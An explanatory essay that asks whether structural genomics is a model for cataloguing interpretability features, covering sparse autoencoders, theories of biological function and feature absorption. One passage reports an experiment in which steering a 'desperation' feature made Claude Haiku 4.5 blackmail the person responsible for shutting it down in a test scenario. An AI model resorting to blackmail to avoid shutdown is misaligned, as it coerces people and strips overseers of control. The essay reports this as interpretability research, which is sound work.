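# Structure before function: whether structural genomics is a template for cataloguing the components of AI models

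## Proteins, neural networks and the two kinds of catalogue

Structural genomics is the large-scale determination of protein structures. Researchers choose proteins to cover whole genomes or protein families, rather than to answer a question about one protein. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) dates the first programmes to between 1997 and 2000, when genome sequencing was turning up genes far faster than biologists could find out what their products did. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, has recently run into a similar problem. Researchers can now list millions of components of a single language model, but they have described what far fewer of them do.

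Biologists began cataloguing protein structures about twenty years before AI researchers began cataloguing network components. Their experience may be useful to the newer field if the two kinds of catalogue are similar enough.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. A gene fixes that order, so anyone who has read the gene can write down the sequence. Most chains fold into a compact shape, and the positions of all the atoms are the protein's structure.

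Long protein chains often fold in several separate pieces called domains, each of which folds independently and recurs in different proteins. A fold is the overall three-dimensional arrangement of a domain's chain: which stretches coil into helices, which lie side by side as strands, and in what order the chain runs through them. Many different proteins can have the same fold. A protein family is a group of proteins whose sequences are similar enough to imply common descent and a shared fold. Biologists can sort proteins into families by comparing sequences, which takes little work. To sort proteins into folds, they usually need to have the structures determined first.

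The main method is X-ray crystallography. A laboratory copies the gene into a host such as the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the protein in quantity. The laboratory purifies and crystallizes the protein, fires X-rays at a crystal and records how they scatter. A computer turns the scattering pattern into a map of where the electrons are, and the crystallographer fits the chain of atoms into the map. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) needs no crystal. It measures how atomic nuclei in a dissolved protein respond to a magnetic field, which gives distances between atoms, and a computer searches for shapes that fit those distances. Any stage can fail, and Michalska and Joachimiak, who belong to an American structural genomics centre, concede that the success rate of the early production lines was not very high.

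The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) was the US structural genomics programme. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences funded it from 2000 to 2015, and it determined more than 9,400 structures, nearly 90% of them by crystallography. AlphaFold is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and related sequences in other organisms.

Structural genomics programmes mostly solved the structures of representatives of protein families in the laboratory and modelled the rest. This second step, homology modelling, predicts a protein's structure from the solved structure of a relative.

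### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results of the calculation, called activations, vary with the input.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, so each vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights and its own pattern of positions to read from. The other layers, called feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, process each position separately. Their hidden units are the neurons.

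*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the running sum. The weights determine this vector, so only the amount added varies with the input. The architecture determines how many neurons and heads a network has, and anyone with the weights can count them.

Many neurons looked unintelligible when researchers examined them one at a time, though they would otherwise be the obvious thing to catalogue. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. On this view, the unit to look for is the feature,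 a direction in the network's activations that stands for one concept. A direction combines the activations of neurons in fixed proportions, and a single neuron may contribute to many directions.

A network that stores two features in one number shows how features can overlap. The features have strengths f₁ and f₂, both zero or positive, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first feature is present, h is positive and equals f₁, and if only the second is present, h is negative and equals −f₂. A rule that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second therefore makes mistakes only when an input contains both. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 2, h is 1, and the rule returns a first feature of strength 1 and no second feature. Such errors are called interference, and they do little harm if the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. In the survey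 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that for two features in one dimension, the unexplained share of the variance approaches zero as the features get rarer, provided the reading rule has a cut-off at zero like the one above. A purely linear rule leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

Researchers dispute how much superposition occurs in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of Inception v1. A month later, he and his colleagues published an atlas of neurons to accompany *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons in language models can be described concisely. The field now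 has catalogues of both neurons and features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts do overlap, a catalogue of them needs some way to pull them apart. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. The researcher runs a large amount of text through the network, records the activation vector at one chosen place for every token, and trains the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few active features at a time. In its original form, and with the symbols slightly simplified from those of Shi and colleagues, the SAE computes

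z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

and training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the recorded vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The symbols mean this:

- h is a recorded activation vector, a list of m numbers.
- U is a table of weights with n rows and m columns, and b is a list of n numbers. Between them they give each of the n features a score.
- ReLU replaces every negative score with zero and leaves the others alone.
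- z is the resulting list of n feature strengths, most of them zero.
- D is a table with m rows and n columns. Each column is the direction of one feature, with its length held at one.
- c is a constant list of m numbers, added every time.
- ĥ is the rebuilt vector.
- ‖h − ĥ‖₂² is the reconstruction error: the sum of the squared differences between the recorded vector and the rebuilt one.
- ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ is a positive number, set by the researcher, that says how heavily this sum counts. The product is the sparsity penalty.

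The first term alone would favour using as many features as it takes to copy h exactly. The second penalises feature strength, so using a feature lowers the total only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The columns of D need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns to match, without changing the reconstruction.

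The penalty also affects which features training produces. For example, two features along the axes can rebuild the activation vector (1, 1) at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, while one feature along the diagonal can rebuild it at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If that combination is common in the data, training tends to produce the single diagonal feature, even where the network handles the two components separately. Later designs changed or removed the penalty, partly because it also pushes the strengths of correctly chosen features too low. One of them, TopK, instead keeps a set number of the highest scores for each token.

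The number n is the dictionary width, the number of features the SAE can learn. The researcher chooses it before training, and it is usually far larger than m. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compared it to a knob that sets the resolution at which one views the model, with more features giving a finer picture. According to Shi and colleagues, one dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a width of 34 million, but only about 12 million of its features are ever active. They caution that no dictionary's width is a count of the features in the network.

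An SAE finds its directions from activations alone, and researchers typically label a feature, "French text" for instance, by looking at passages where it is active. A feature found and labelled this way could still play no part in what the network does next. One way to check is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off and measure what changes. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, ablating one French-detecting neuron raised the prediction error of a model with 70 million weights by 8%. Ablating a French-detecting neuron in a model about a hundred times larger raised that model's error by only 0.2%, so the larger model hardly depends on it.

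Steering means raising or lowering a component's activity instead of removing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". Their features came from a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the output of the MLP layers, and some seemed to stand for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a label alone, because the model's output changed as it should if the label is right.

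### The template

Interpretability researchers have compared their work with biology for years. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) quotes a 2020 article of his own that called the study of small groups of connected features a "cellular biology of deep learning" and imagined a "periodic table of visual features". Lindsey and colleagues liken features to cells but warn that cells are well defined and features are not. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) groups network components by how they respond together, much as geneticists group genes. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* brought up the Human Genome Project, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, replied, "We think about that analogy a lot."

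These are comparisons with cells, genes and the genome. Structural genomics makes for a stricter one, since it had a definite order of work and published figures on how far it had got. Whether the comparison holds for networks is something to test and not to assume. The order of work has five steps:

1. **List the parts.** Sequenced genomes give the proteins an organism can make.
2. **Choose which to solve.** The programmes looked for proteins unlike any whose structure was already known.
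3. **Solve them**, by crystallography or NMR.
4. **Classify them.** Biologists compare each new structure with the old ones and assign its domains to folds, or declare a new fold.
5. **Infer what they do**, from the shape and from whatever is known about proteins of similar shape.

One of the PSI's centres took a protein called Hcp1, from the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, through most of this process. Its family was a good target because it occurs widely in one large group of bacteria and its sequences had little in common with any protein of known structure. The solved structure showed six copies of the protein in a ring, and Michalska and Joachimiak explain that such rings can stack into a wide channel through which the bacterium secretes other proteins. The example slightly overstates how much the method revealed, because biologists already suspected that the family belonged to a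 secretion apparatus and used the structure to learn how the protein might work there.

For a network, the first step would be to list neurons, attention heads or SAE features, and the last would be to infer a component's role in the model's behaviour and check it by steering and ablation. The steps in between are harder to translate. Solving a protein's structure gives a crystallographer a set of atomic coordinates. It is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a feature, because every weight of the network was readable from the start.

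Cataloguing first makes sense, for AI models as for proteins, if descriptions made without a particular question in mind help to answer later ones. People in both fields have had doubts about this. The US government let the PSI lapse in 2015 after years of complaints about its cost. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had been to decompose models fully into components, had moved much of its effort to safety problems that it can help with in the next 6 to 18 months.

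The other question is whether the tests of completeness carry over to AI models. Structural genomics could report its coverage, the share of a stated total that a catalogue accounts for, because sequencing supplied totals such as the number of proteins in a genome or the number of known protein families. A catalogue of neurons also has a total, which the architecture fixes. For a catalogue of features, researchers would still have to find one. They can't use the SAE's dictionary width, because they choose it before training.

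## What counts as structure and what counts as function

Structural genomics determined the structures of proteins before their functions. A laboratory can work in that order only if it can describe a component's structure without describing what the component does. This is easy for proteins, but it is doubtful whether it can be done for the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a neural network. There is a good argument that a catalogue of those features starts from function.

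### What a protein is and what it does

A protein's structure is a list of its atoms with three coordinates for each. Two laboratories could agree on every coordinate without knowing what the protein is for. This suggests that a description of any kind of component is structural if someone could write it down and check it without mentioning the component's role. For Hcp1, a bacterial protein whose structure one of the PSI's centres solved, "six copies form a ring" is a structural description. "The rings stack into a channel" is not quite structural, because a channel is for letting something through.

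Proteins that change shape are a harder case. Some enzymes form the pocket where they catalyse reactions only after a small molecule binds, so a crystal of the enzyme alone does not show the pocket. Such a protein has more than one structure, and a full description has to give the conditions for each. It can give them without mentioning function ("with this molecule bound"), though a crystallographer usually needs some idea of the function to know which molecule to add.

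The word "function" covers several things. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary in which biologists record what gene products do, separates molecular function, biological process and cellular component, which mostly means location. *The Gene Ontology and the Meaning of Biological Function* (Thomas, 2017) illustrates the scheme with DNA replication in yeast. The molecular function of CDC9, one of the proteins involved, is to join pieces of DNA, the biological process it contributes to is DNA replication, and its location is the nucleus.

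According to the Gene Ontology's overview, molecular function terms describe an activity without specifying where, when or in what context it happens. A biological process is a larger programme with an outcome, such as cell division, and normally involves many proteins. Location is the weakest clue to what a protein does because, as Thomas points out, many proteins known to work outside the cell are also found in the Golgi apparatus before they are transported. Biologists often know one of these things about a protein but not the others. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84% of human protein-coding genes have at least one entry in the ontology's reviewed set, but only 47% have entries for function, process and location.

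The term "molecular function" is also ambiguous. *Why functions are not special dispositions* objects that the Gene Ontology has used it both for an activity and for the capability to perform that activity. An enzyme in a freezer has the capability but shows no activity. The same ambiguity arises for a network component that is inactive on every text a researcher has tried.

### Causal role and selected effect

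A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Almost everyone would call pumping its function and the noise a side effect, but philosophers disagree about why.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, tied function to a particular way of explaining things. To explain how an assembly line can build a product, one breaks the job into simpler tasks and shows how the stations, in their arrangement, carry them out. A station's function is whatever the explanation needs it to do. His definition, with the Greek letters replaced, runs as follows. Part x has the function of doing F in system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if

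- x is capable of doing F in s, and
- A adequately explains how s can do G, partly by appeal to x's capacity to do F.

For the heart, s is the circulatory system, G is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body, and F is pumping. The heart also thumps, but its thumping does not help explain how the system carries these things.

However, someone could choose a different G. The circulatory system also has the capacity to make a characteristic noise, and the heart's throb helps explain it. Cummins raised this case himself and answered that such an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and that the parts are organized in a complex way. The heart's throb explains very little about the system's noise because both are the same kind of sound. By this standard, the difference between pumping and throbbing is one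 of degree, and Cummins conceded that this may be "philosophically disappointing".

The rival account defines function by history. Larry Wright's 1973 paper *Functions* proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Millikan gave a fuller definition in her 1984 book and restated it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Roughly, an item has F as its proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. (A further clause covers things that such items produce.) People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped. Thumping is not a proper function of hearts, because it did nothing to get them copied. Biologists call this kind of function selected-effect function, and they call Cummins's kind causal-role function.

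The two accounts disagree about broken parts. A diseased heart that cannot pump fails the first condition of Cummins's definition, but for Millikan pumping is still its function, which it is failing to perform. They also disagree about the heart of a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by cosmic accident. That heart would have the same causal role as any other, but Millikan accepts that it would have no proper function because it has no history. She thinks Cummins defined what it is for a thing to *function as* a pump, rather than what it is to have that function, which is why his account also applies to clouds that function as rain-makers in the water cycle.

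Later philosophers have brought the two accounts closer together. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* defends an account like Cummins's that allows for malfunctioning parts. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues from the other side that physiologists explaining how a body works already rely on a notion of normal function that Cummins's definition does not provide.

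The ENCODE project catalogued biochemical activity across the human genome without starting from hypotheses about particular genes, and its researchers announced that more than 80% of the genome had a "biochemical function". In *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) attribute that figure to an extremely loose version of the causal-role definition of function. They call consequences with no significance for the organism "mere effects". One of their examples is the ability of most proteins to form crystals, which structural genomics depended on. Thomas concludes from the episode that a large-scale survey yields only candidate functions if it measures activities without reference to any biological process.

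### Components shaped by training

Nobody designs the individual neurons of a language model. At each step of training, a program measures the network's error on some text and moves every weight a little in the direction that should lower the error. Do the resulting components have functions?

The components of an AI model can have causal roles, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two usual tests for them. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching tests whether it is sufficient. In patching, researchers run the network on an input that lacks some piece of information, insert the component's activation from a run that had that information, and see whether the behaviour appears.

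An example from Cummins should make researchers cautious about the first of these tests. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but a surgeon can take it out and the right kidney will do the job. If a network has two components that do the same work, ablating either one alone may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither has a function.

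The selected-effects account is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether training is selection. Millikan's definition requires copies, and a weight late in training is an adjusted version of the earlier weight, not a copy of it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) found it clearer that models undergo something like learning than that they undergo the relevant kind of selection, but noted that learning is enough on some prominent theories. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they have since argued that training is itself a form of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes directly that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing error during training.

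The historical account suits networks better than organisms in one respect. Cummins objected that natural selection cannot explain why an organism has a heart, because success or failure never alters an organism's genetic plan. He argued that mutation alters plans and selection only eliminates the bad ones. Whether or not this objection holds in biology, it fails for training, where the network's errors do alter the weights. A weight has its present value largely because of how earlier changes to it affected the output.

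Some parts of a trained network may never have been useful. A neuron could keep a response from its random starting weights, or acquire one as a by-product, and that response would have no function, like the thump of the heart. Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) illustrates this with Play-Doh, which was sold as a wallpaper cleaner before it became a toy. Language models usually undergo further training after learning to predict text, and this may give an old component a new function.

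Experiments on a finished network cannot establish its history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every ablation and steering experiment would give the same results on both models, yet on Millikan's account the accidental one would have no functions. Researchers who ablate and steer are therefore measuring causal roles. A claim about why training favoured a component needs evidence from the training itself, such as copies of the network saved along the way. A researcher who says that a French-text feature "misfires" on Spanish is implicitly making such a claim, since a component can misfire only if it is supposed to do something.

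### Three candidates for structure in a network

The simplest candidate is a unit's weights. For a neuron, these are the numbers it uses to read the running sum of the layers' contributions and the vector it adds back to that sum. They pass the test because anyone can list them without running the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that inspecting a model's parameters does not reveal its functional capacities, as we would expect if the parameters are structure.

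Another candidate is a direction in activation space. A direction written as a list of numbers also passes the test. But there are infinitely many directions, all equally easy to write down, so the interesting claim in a catalogue of features is that the directions it lists are the ones worth listing. An SAE cannot make that selection from the weights alone.

The connections between components are the last candidate. Suppose that an early neuron adds the vector v to the running sum for each unit of its activation, and that a later neuron reads the sum with weights u. If we leave aside the rescaling that transformers do between layers, and any route through other components, the direct connection from the early neuron to the later one has the strength

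u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

Calculating the strength requires no text. With v = (2, 0, −1) and u = (1, 3, 1), the strength is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so raising the early neuron's activation by 1 raises the later neuron's score by 1.

Connections resemble a protein's structure more closely than the other two do. Turning a molecule around changes the coordinates of its atoms but not the distances between them, and a crystallographer cares about the distances. Likewise, rotating the space that contains u and v changes both lists of numbers but not u · v. A researcher also learns little from a neuron's weights without comparing them with what other components write and read, much as a crystallographer learns little about a fold from the position of one atom.

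Connections between learned features are less purely structural. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, weight each direct connection by statistics on how the two features are active together, so that the ranking of connections reflects their effects on realistic text. The measurement therefore depends partly on that text.

### What activates a component and what it causes

The function of a network component consists of what activates it and what its activity causes. A label based on the passages where a feature is most active covers only what activates it. Researchers often add the output tokens that the feature directly makes more likely.

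Goel and colleagues found two features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, for which these descriptions were nearly the same. Both were active on the same token of a prompt asking for the colour of grass, had top passages about green in computer code, and directly promoted green-related tokens. When the researchers inhibited one of them, the model's answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other did not change the answer. That second feature connected to later features about hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

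They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group could change the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
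| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than chance with the top passages alone. There were only ten groups, all deliberately hard, and the researchers present the work as preliminary, so the scores are weak evidence of how well labels work for an ordinary feature. They do show that two features can share a label and have different effects.

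The two halves correspond only loosely to the Gene Ontology's terms. A feature's equivalent of a molecular function is something like what activates it and its immediate effect on the next components. Its part in answering a question about grass is more like a contribution to a biological process. Its location is its layer, which the architecture determines in advance for a neuron.

### Does a catalogue of SAE features start with function?

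An SAE learns from activations, which are the network's responses to text that the researcher chose. Its dictionary includes only directions that are often useful for reconstructing those responses. The labels come from the same responses, so an entry such as "French text" describes when the component responds, which is half of its function. A biologist who compiled a list of proteins by recording which molecules they reacted to, and named each protein after the molecule it reacted to most strongly, would not be doing structural genomics.

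The network's responses to the chosen text determine which column of numbers is included, even if the label "French text" is later deleted. Without the label, the column itself is as free of any role as a set of atomic coordinates. A crystallographer also chooses conditions, and may catch a protein in one shape and miss another, but the chain of amino acids is the same in every crystal because the gene fixes it.

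A better reply is that the other half of the function remains unknown. The SAE's loss doesn't depend on what the network does next. As the green features show, a catalogue can leave much of a feature's function unknown even after labelling, and this gap can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues examined several features that all seemed to concern desperation, in a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Raising one of the features made it blackmail the person, but raising the others did not.

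This reply shows that researchers still have a functional question to answer after they have compiled the catalogue, but it does not make the catalogue one of structures. A labelled SAE dictionary records responses first and leaves effects for later, so it is more like ENCODE's survey of biochemical activity than a collection of protein structures. Under Thomas's rule for such surveys, which seems right for features too, a feature's label describes a candidate function until someone has steered or ablated the feature.

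### The same weights on two bodies of text

Suppose two researchers have identical copies of a language model. One runs it on French novels and the other on Python code, and each describes what they find.

| Description | Is it the same for both researchers? |
|---|---|
| A neuron's weights | Yes |
| The direct connection between two neurons | Yes |
| A neuron's activation on one particular passage | Yes |
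| The passages that most activate a neuron, and so its label | No |
| The features of an SAE trained on the text | Not necessarily |
| Connections weighted by joint activity | Not necessarily |
| The average damage from ablating a neuron | Not necessarily |
| What training favoured a neuron for | Yes |

Two researchers who study the same neuron on different text may label it differently, even though it would respond identically to any passage they both gave it. If a neuron responds to accented letters, a researcher who studies it on French text might call it a French neuron, while one who sees accents mostly in code that converts between character sets might call it a text-encoding neuron. Each has mistaken part of what the neuron responds to for the whole, and more varied text would correct both of them.

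With an SAE, the choice of training text can change the list of components as well as their labels. Suppose the activation vectors at one point in the network have only two numbers, and that the novels produce only (1, 0) and (0, 1) while the code produces only (1, 1). An SAE trained on the novels can rebuild each vector with one feature along an axis, at strength 1. An SAE trained on the code does better with a single diagonal feature, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using both axes. The first researcher's catalogue then has two features in use and the second's has one, though the network's weights are the same. This example is invented, and real dictionaries may differ by less. The researchers could also share one SAE trained on a broad mixture of text, but their features would then match only because they had agreed on the text.

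Cummins's essay describes a biological counterpart, the contractile vacuole. In single-celled animals that live in fresh water, this organelle expels the water that constantly seeps in. Some marine species also have it, but they lose water to their surroundings, so it cannot have the same function there. An anatomist would still list the organelle for both animals, whereas the features an SAE lists for a network might change with the text.

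## What fixes the list of parts: genes and learned features

Biologists can list an organism's proteins before solving any of their structures. The genome supplies the list, and each protein's amino-acid sequence largely determines its fold. Neither is true of a neural network's features. The dictionary width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the text it trains on and the random numbers it starts from affect which features a researcher gets. This dependence could be a defect of the tool, or it could mean that the network has no single correct list of features.

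### From gene to fold

DNA is a chain of four kinds of bases. Each group of three bases codes for one amino acid, and certain groups mark where a protein begins and ends. To list a bacterium's proteins, a program mostly needs to scan the genome for long stretches between a start and a stop. This is harder in animals and plants, where the coding stretches are scattered along each gene and cells can join them in different combinations, so one gene may produce several proteins. Cells also trim finished proteins or attach other molecules to them. A protein list derived from a genome is therefore incomplete, but two laboratories that read the same genome will list nearly the same amino-acid chains.

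The idea that a protein chain largely folds itself into shape began as an assumption. Francis Crick made it in 1958, when he proposed that the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids. It let him set aside the problem of folding, and *Crick's sequence hypothesis* calls it pure expediency.

Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues supplied the evidence in 1961 with ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts RNA. Four bonds between sulphur atoms help hold its chain in shape. The researchers broke these bonds and unfolded the chain with urea, and the enzyme later folded itself back into its active form. Eight amino acids supply the sulphur atoms, which can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, only one of which is natural. *Ways and means of coping with uncertainties* describes a further test, which started with a mixture of scrambled pairings. With the urea gone and a little of a chemical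 present that lets the bonds break and re-form, the mixture turned into a single product that nobody could distinguish from the natural enzyme. Nothing else in the test tube carried information about the shape, so the sequence must have determined it.

Anfinsen gave the principle its usual form in 1973, stating that a protein's natural structure is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy in its normal surroundings. Gibbs free energy is the quantity that falls in any spontaneous change at constant temperature and pressure. In the wording that *Molecular Recognition and Self-Organization in Life Phenomena* quotes, the surroundings include the solvent, the acidity, the temperature and any metal ions or helper molecules. *The Anfinsen Dogma* adds that the minimum must be unique, stable and within reach of the folding chain. It also reports a repeat of the ribonuclease experiment, which found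 that the textbook account overstates the enzyme's recovery, because the enzyme does not fully recover unless the solution helps it to reshuffle its bonds. This finding corrects the account of speed and conditions but does not contradict the principle, since a reshuffling solution contains no information about the right shape.

### Where the sequence settles less

Some proteins have no single most stable structure. Disordered proteins, and disordered stretches of otherwise folded ones, shift among many shapes and may settle only when they bind a partner. They are on the genome's list of parts, but crystallographers have no single structure to report for them. Fold-switching proteins have more than one stable structure. Human lymphotactin, a signalling protein, switches between two unrelated folds, each of which binds different molecules.

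Biologists have also proposed prions and amyloids as exceptions to Anfinsen's principle. In these, many copies of a protein clump together into fibres that can be more stable than the natural fold. *Beyond Misfolding* replies that the principle concerns shape changes within one molecule, not clumping. The reply is fair to Anfinsen, but it also concedes that a biologist cannot tell from the sequence alone which state a protein will be in when it is crowded.

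Dividing a chain into domains takes judgement even when the structure is clear. In *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains*, Lau, Bordin and colleagues (2024) divided the structures that AlphaFold had predicted for more than 200 million sequences. They ran three programs on each protein and kept a domain only where at least two of them agreed. Established databases also define domains differently. CATH will divide a structure into smaller units where SCOP might keep it whole, because SCOP also considers whether a unit recurs elsewhere. Beta-propellers are hard to classify because they consist of similar blades around a ring, and biologists treat the whole ring as one domain although each blade looks rather like a domain itself.

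Lau and colleagues found no exact boundary between a new protein fold and a very divergent example of an old one, so they ranked their candidates by novelty instead of sorting them into new and old.

A gene fixes a protein's chain of amino acids, but biologists building a structural catalogue decide, partly by convention, where to divide that chain into domains and what to call them. Still, each amino acid normally belongs to at most one domain, and two biologists who disagree can compare their divisions along the same chain and see exactly where they differ.

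### Three ways to lack a sequence

Someone who says that no gene sequence fixes a network's components could mean any of these claims:

- **Nothing lists them.** A file of weights has entries for neurons and attention heads, but it has none for features.
- **One trained network divides in several ways.** Two sets of features may account for the same activations equally well.
- **Retraining gives a different network**, whose components may differ for that reason alone.

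Whether a description of one model carries over to a retrained one is a separate question from whether a single model has a definite set of parts. A network could come without a list of its parts and still divide in only one sensible way. Genes don't label protein domains, for example, but biologists find most of them anyway. In that case, researchers would have to work harder to find the parts and would be unsure whether they had found them all. If a network divides in several sensible ways, more work won't produce the correct list, because there isn't one. Cataloguing neurons avoids both problems, since the architecture lists them, but it assumes that neurons are the right units.

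### A dictionary that gains from a composite

The same activations can be divided into features in several ways. For example, the activations at some point in a network might be pairs of numbers that take the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often. An SAE with two features, one along each axis, can reconstruct all three exactly. An SAE with a wider dictionary could add a third feature along the diagonal.

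| Activation | Active features, width 2 | Active features, width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 4/3 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so they cannot be distinguished by reconstruction error. Sparsity favours the wider one. So does the original SAE penalty, which is on total strength: it averages 4/3 for the two axes alone and (1 + 1 + √2)/3, or about 1.14, when the diagonal is added.

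The network may not use the diagonal. If later layers read the two numbers separately, the third feature is just a label for two things that occur together. If a later neuron responds only when both numbers are high, the combination has a role of its own. The activations are the same in either case, so SAE training favors the same features. The two dictionaries come from the same text and the same network, and differ only in width.

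Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for each coloured shape. With nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active at a time, so the pressure for sparsity favours these composites. However, composites use up width quickly. Three properties of ten values each give 30 simple features but 1,000 combinations, so a limit on width works against composites.

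Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of eight widths, from 768 to 98,304, all trained on one layer of the small language model GPT-2, to see whether this happens in practice. They were testing whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further).

They tested completeness by moving features from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improved, the narrower SAE had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the narrowest, and adding such features to the narrowest SAE tended to reduce its error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". This is good evidence that narrow SAEs leave things out, as expected, since 768 features can hardly cover everything a language model represents.

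To test whether features are atomic, they trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions in a dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given labels for the simpler features, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

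But the simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the originals. And a network might well use "Einstein" as a unit, for example to recall who published the theory of relativity, even if its direction overlaps with the one for scientists. The experiment shows that wide dictionaries contain many entries that can be rebuilt from simpler ones, but it doesn't show whether the network itself builds them that way.

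### Splitting and absorption

When a researcher widens a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for mathematics may become features for algebra and geometry. This feature splitting need not do much harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants to detect words that begin with L in either case can use both features.

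Absorption, which they were the first to describe, is worse because it is hard to notice. It happens when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. In a variant of the earlier example, the first number stands for "starts with S" and the second for "is the word short", so the activation (0, 1) never occurs. If (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, two features along the axes need 1.5 active features on average. An SAE can reduce this to 1, with the same width and still perfect reconstruction, by keeping the first feature and replacing the second with the diagonal. But the feature that seems to mean "starts with S" then no longer activates on "short", because the "short" feature has absorbed that part.

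Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with four known features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, absorption appeared as described.

They then found it in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature tracked words that start with S quite well but did not respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Ablating that feature reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other. Once the researchers had removed the slight "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the absorbed part had caused the drop.

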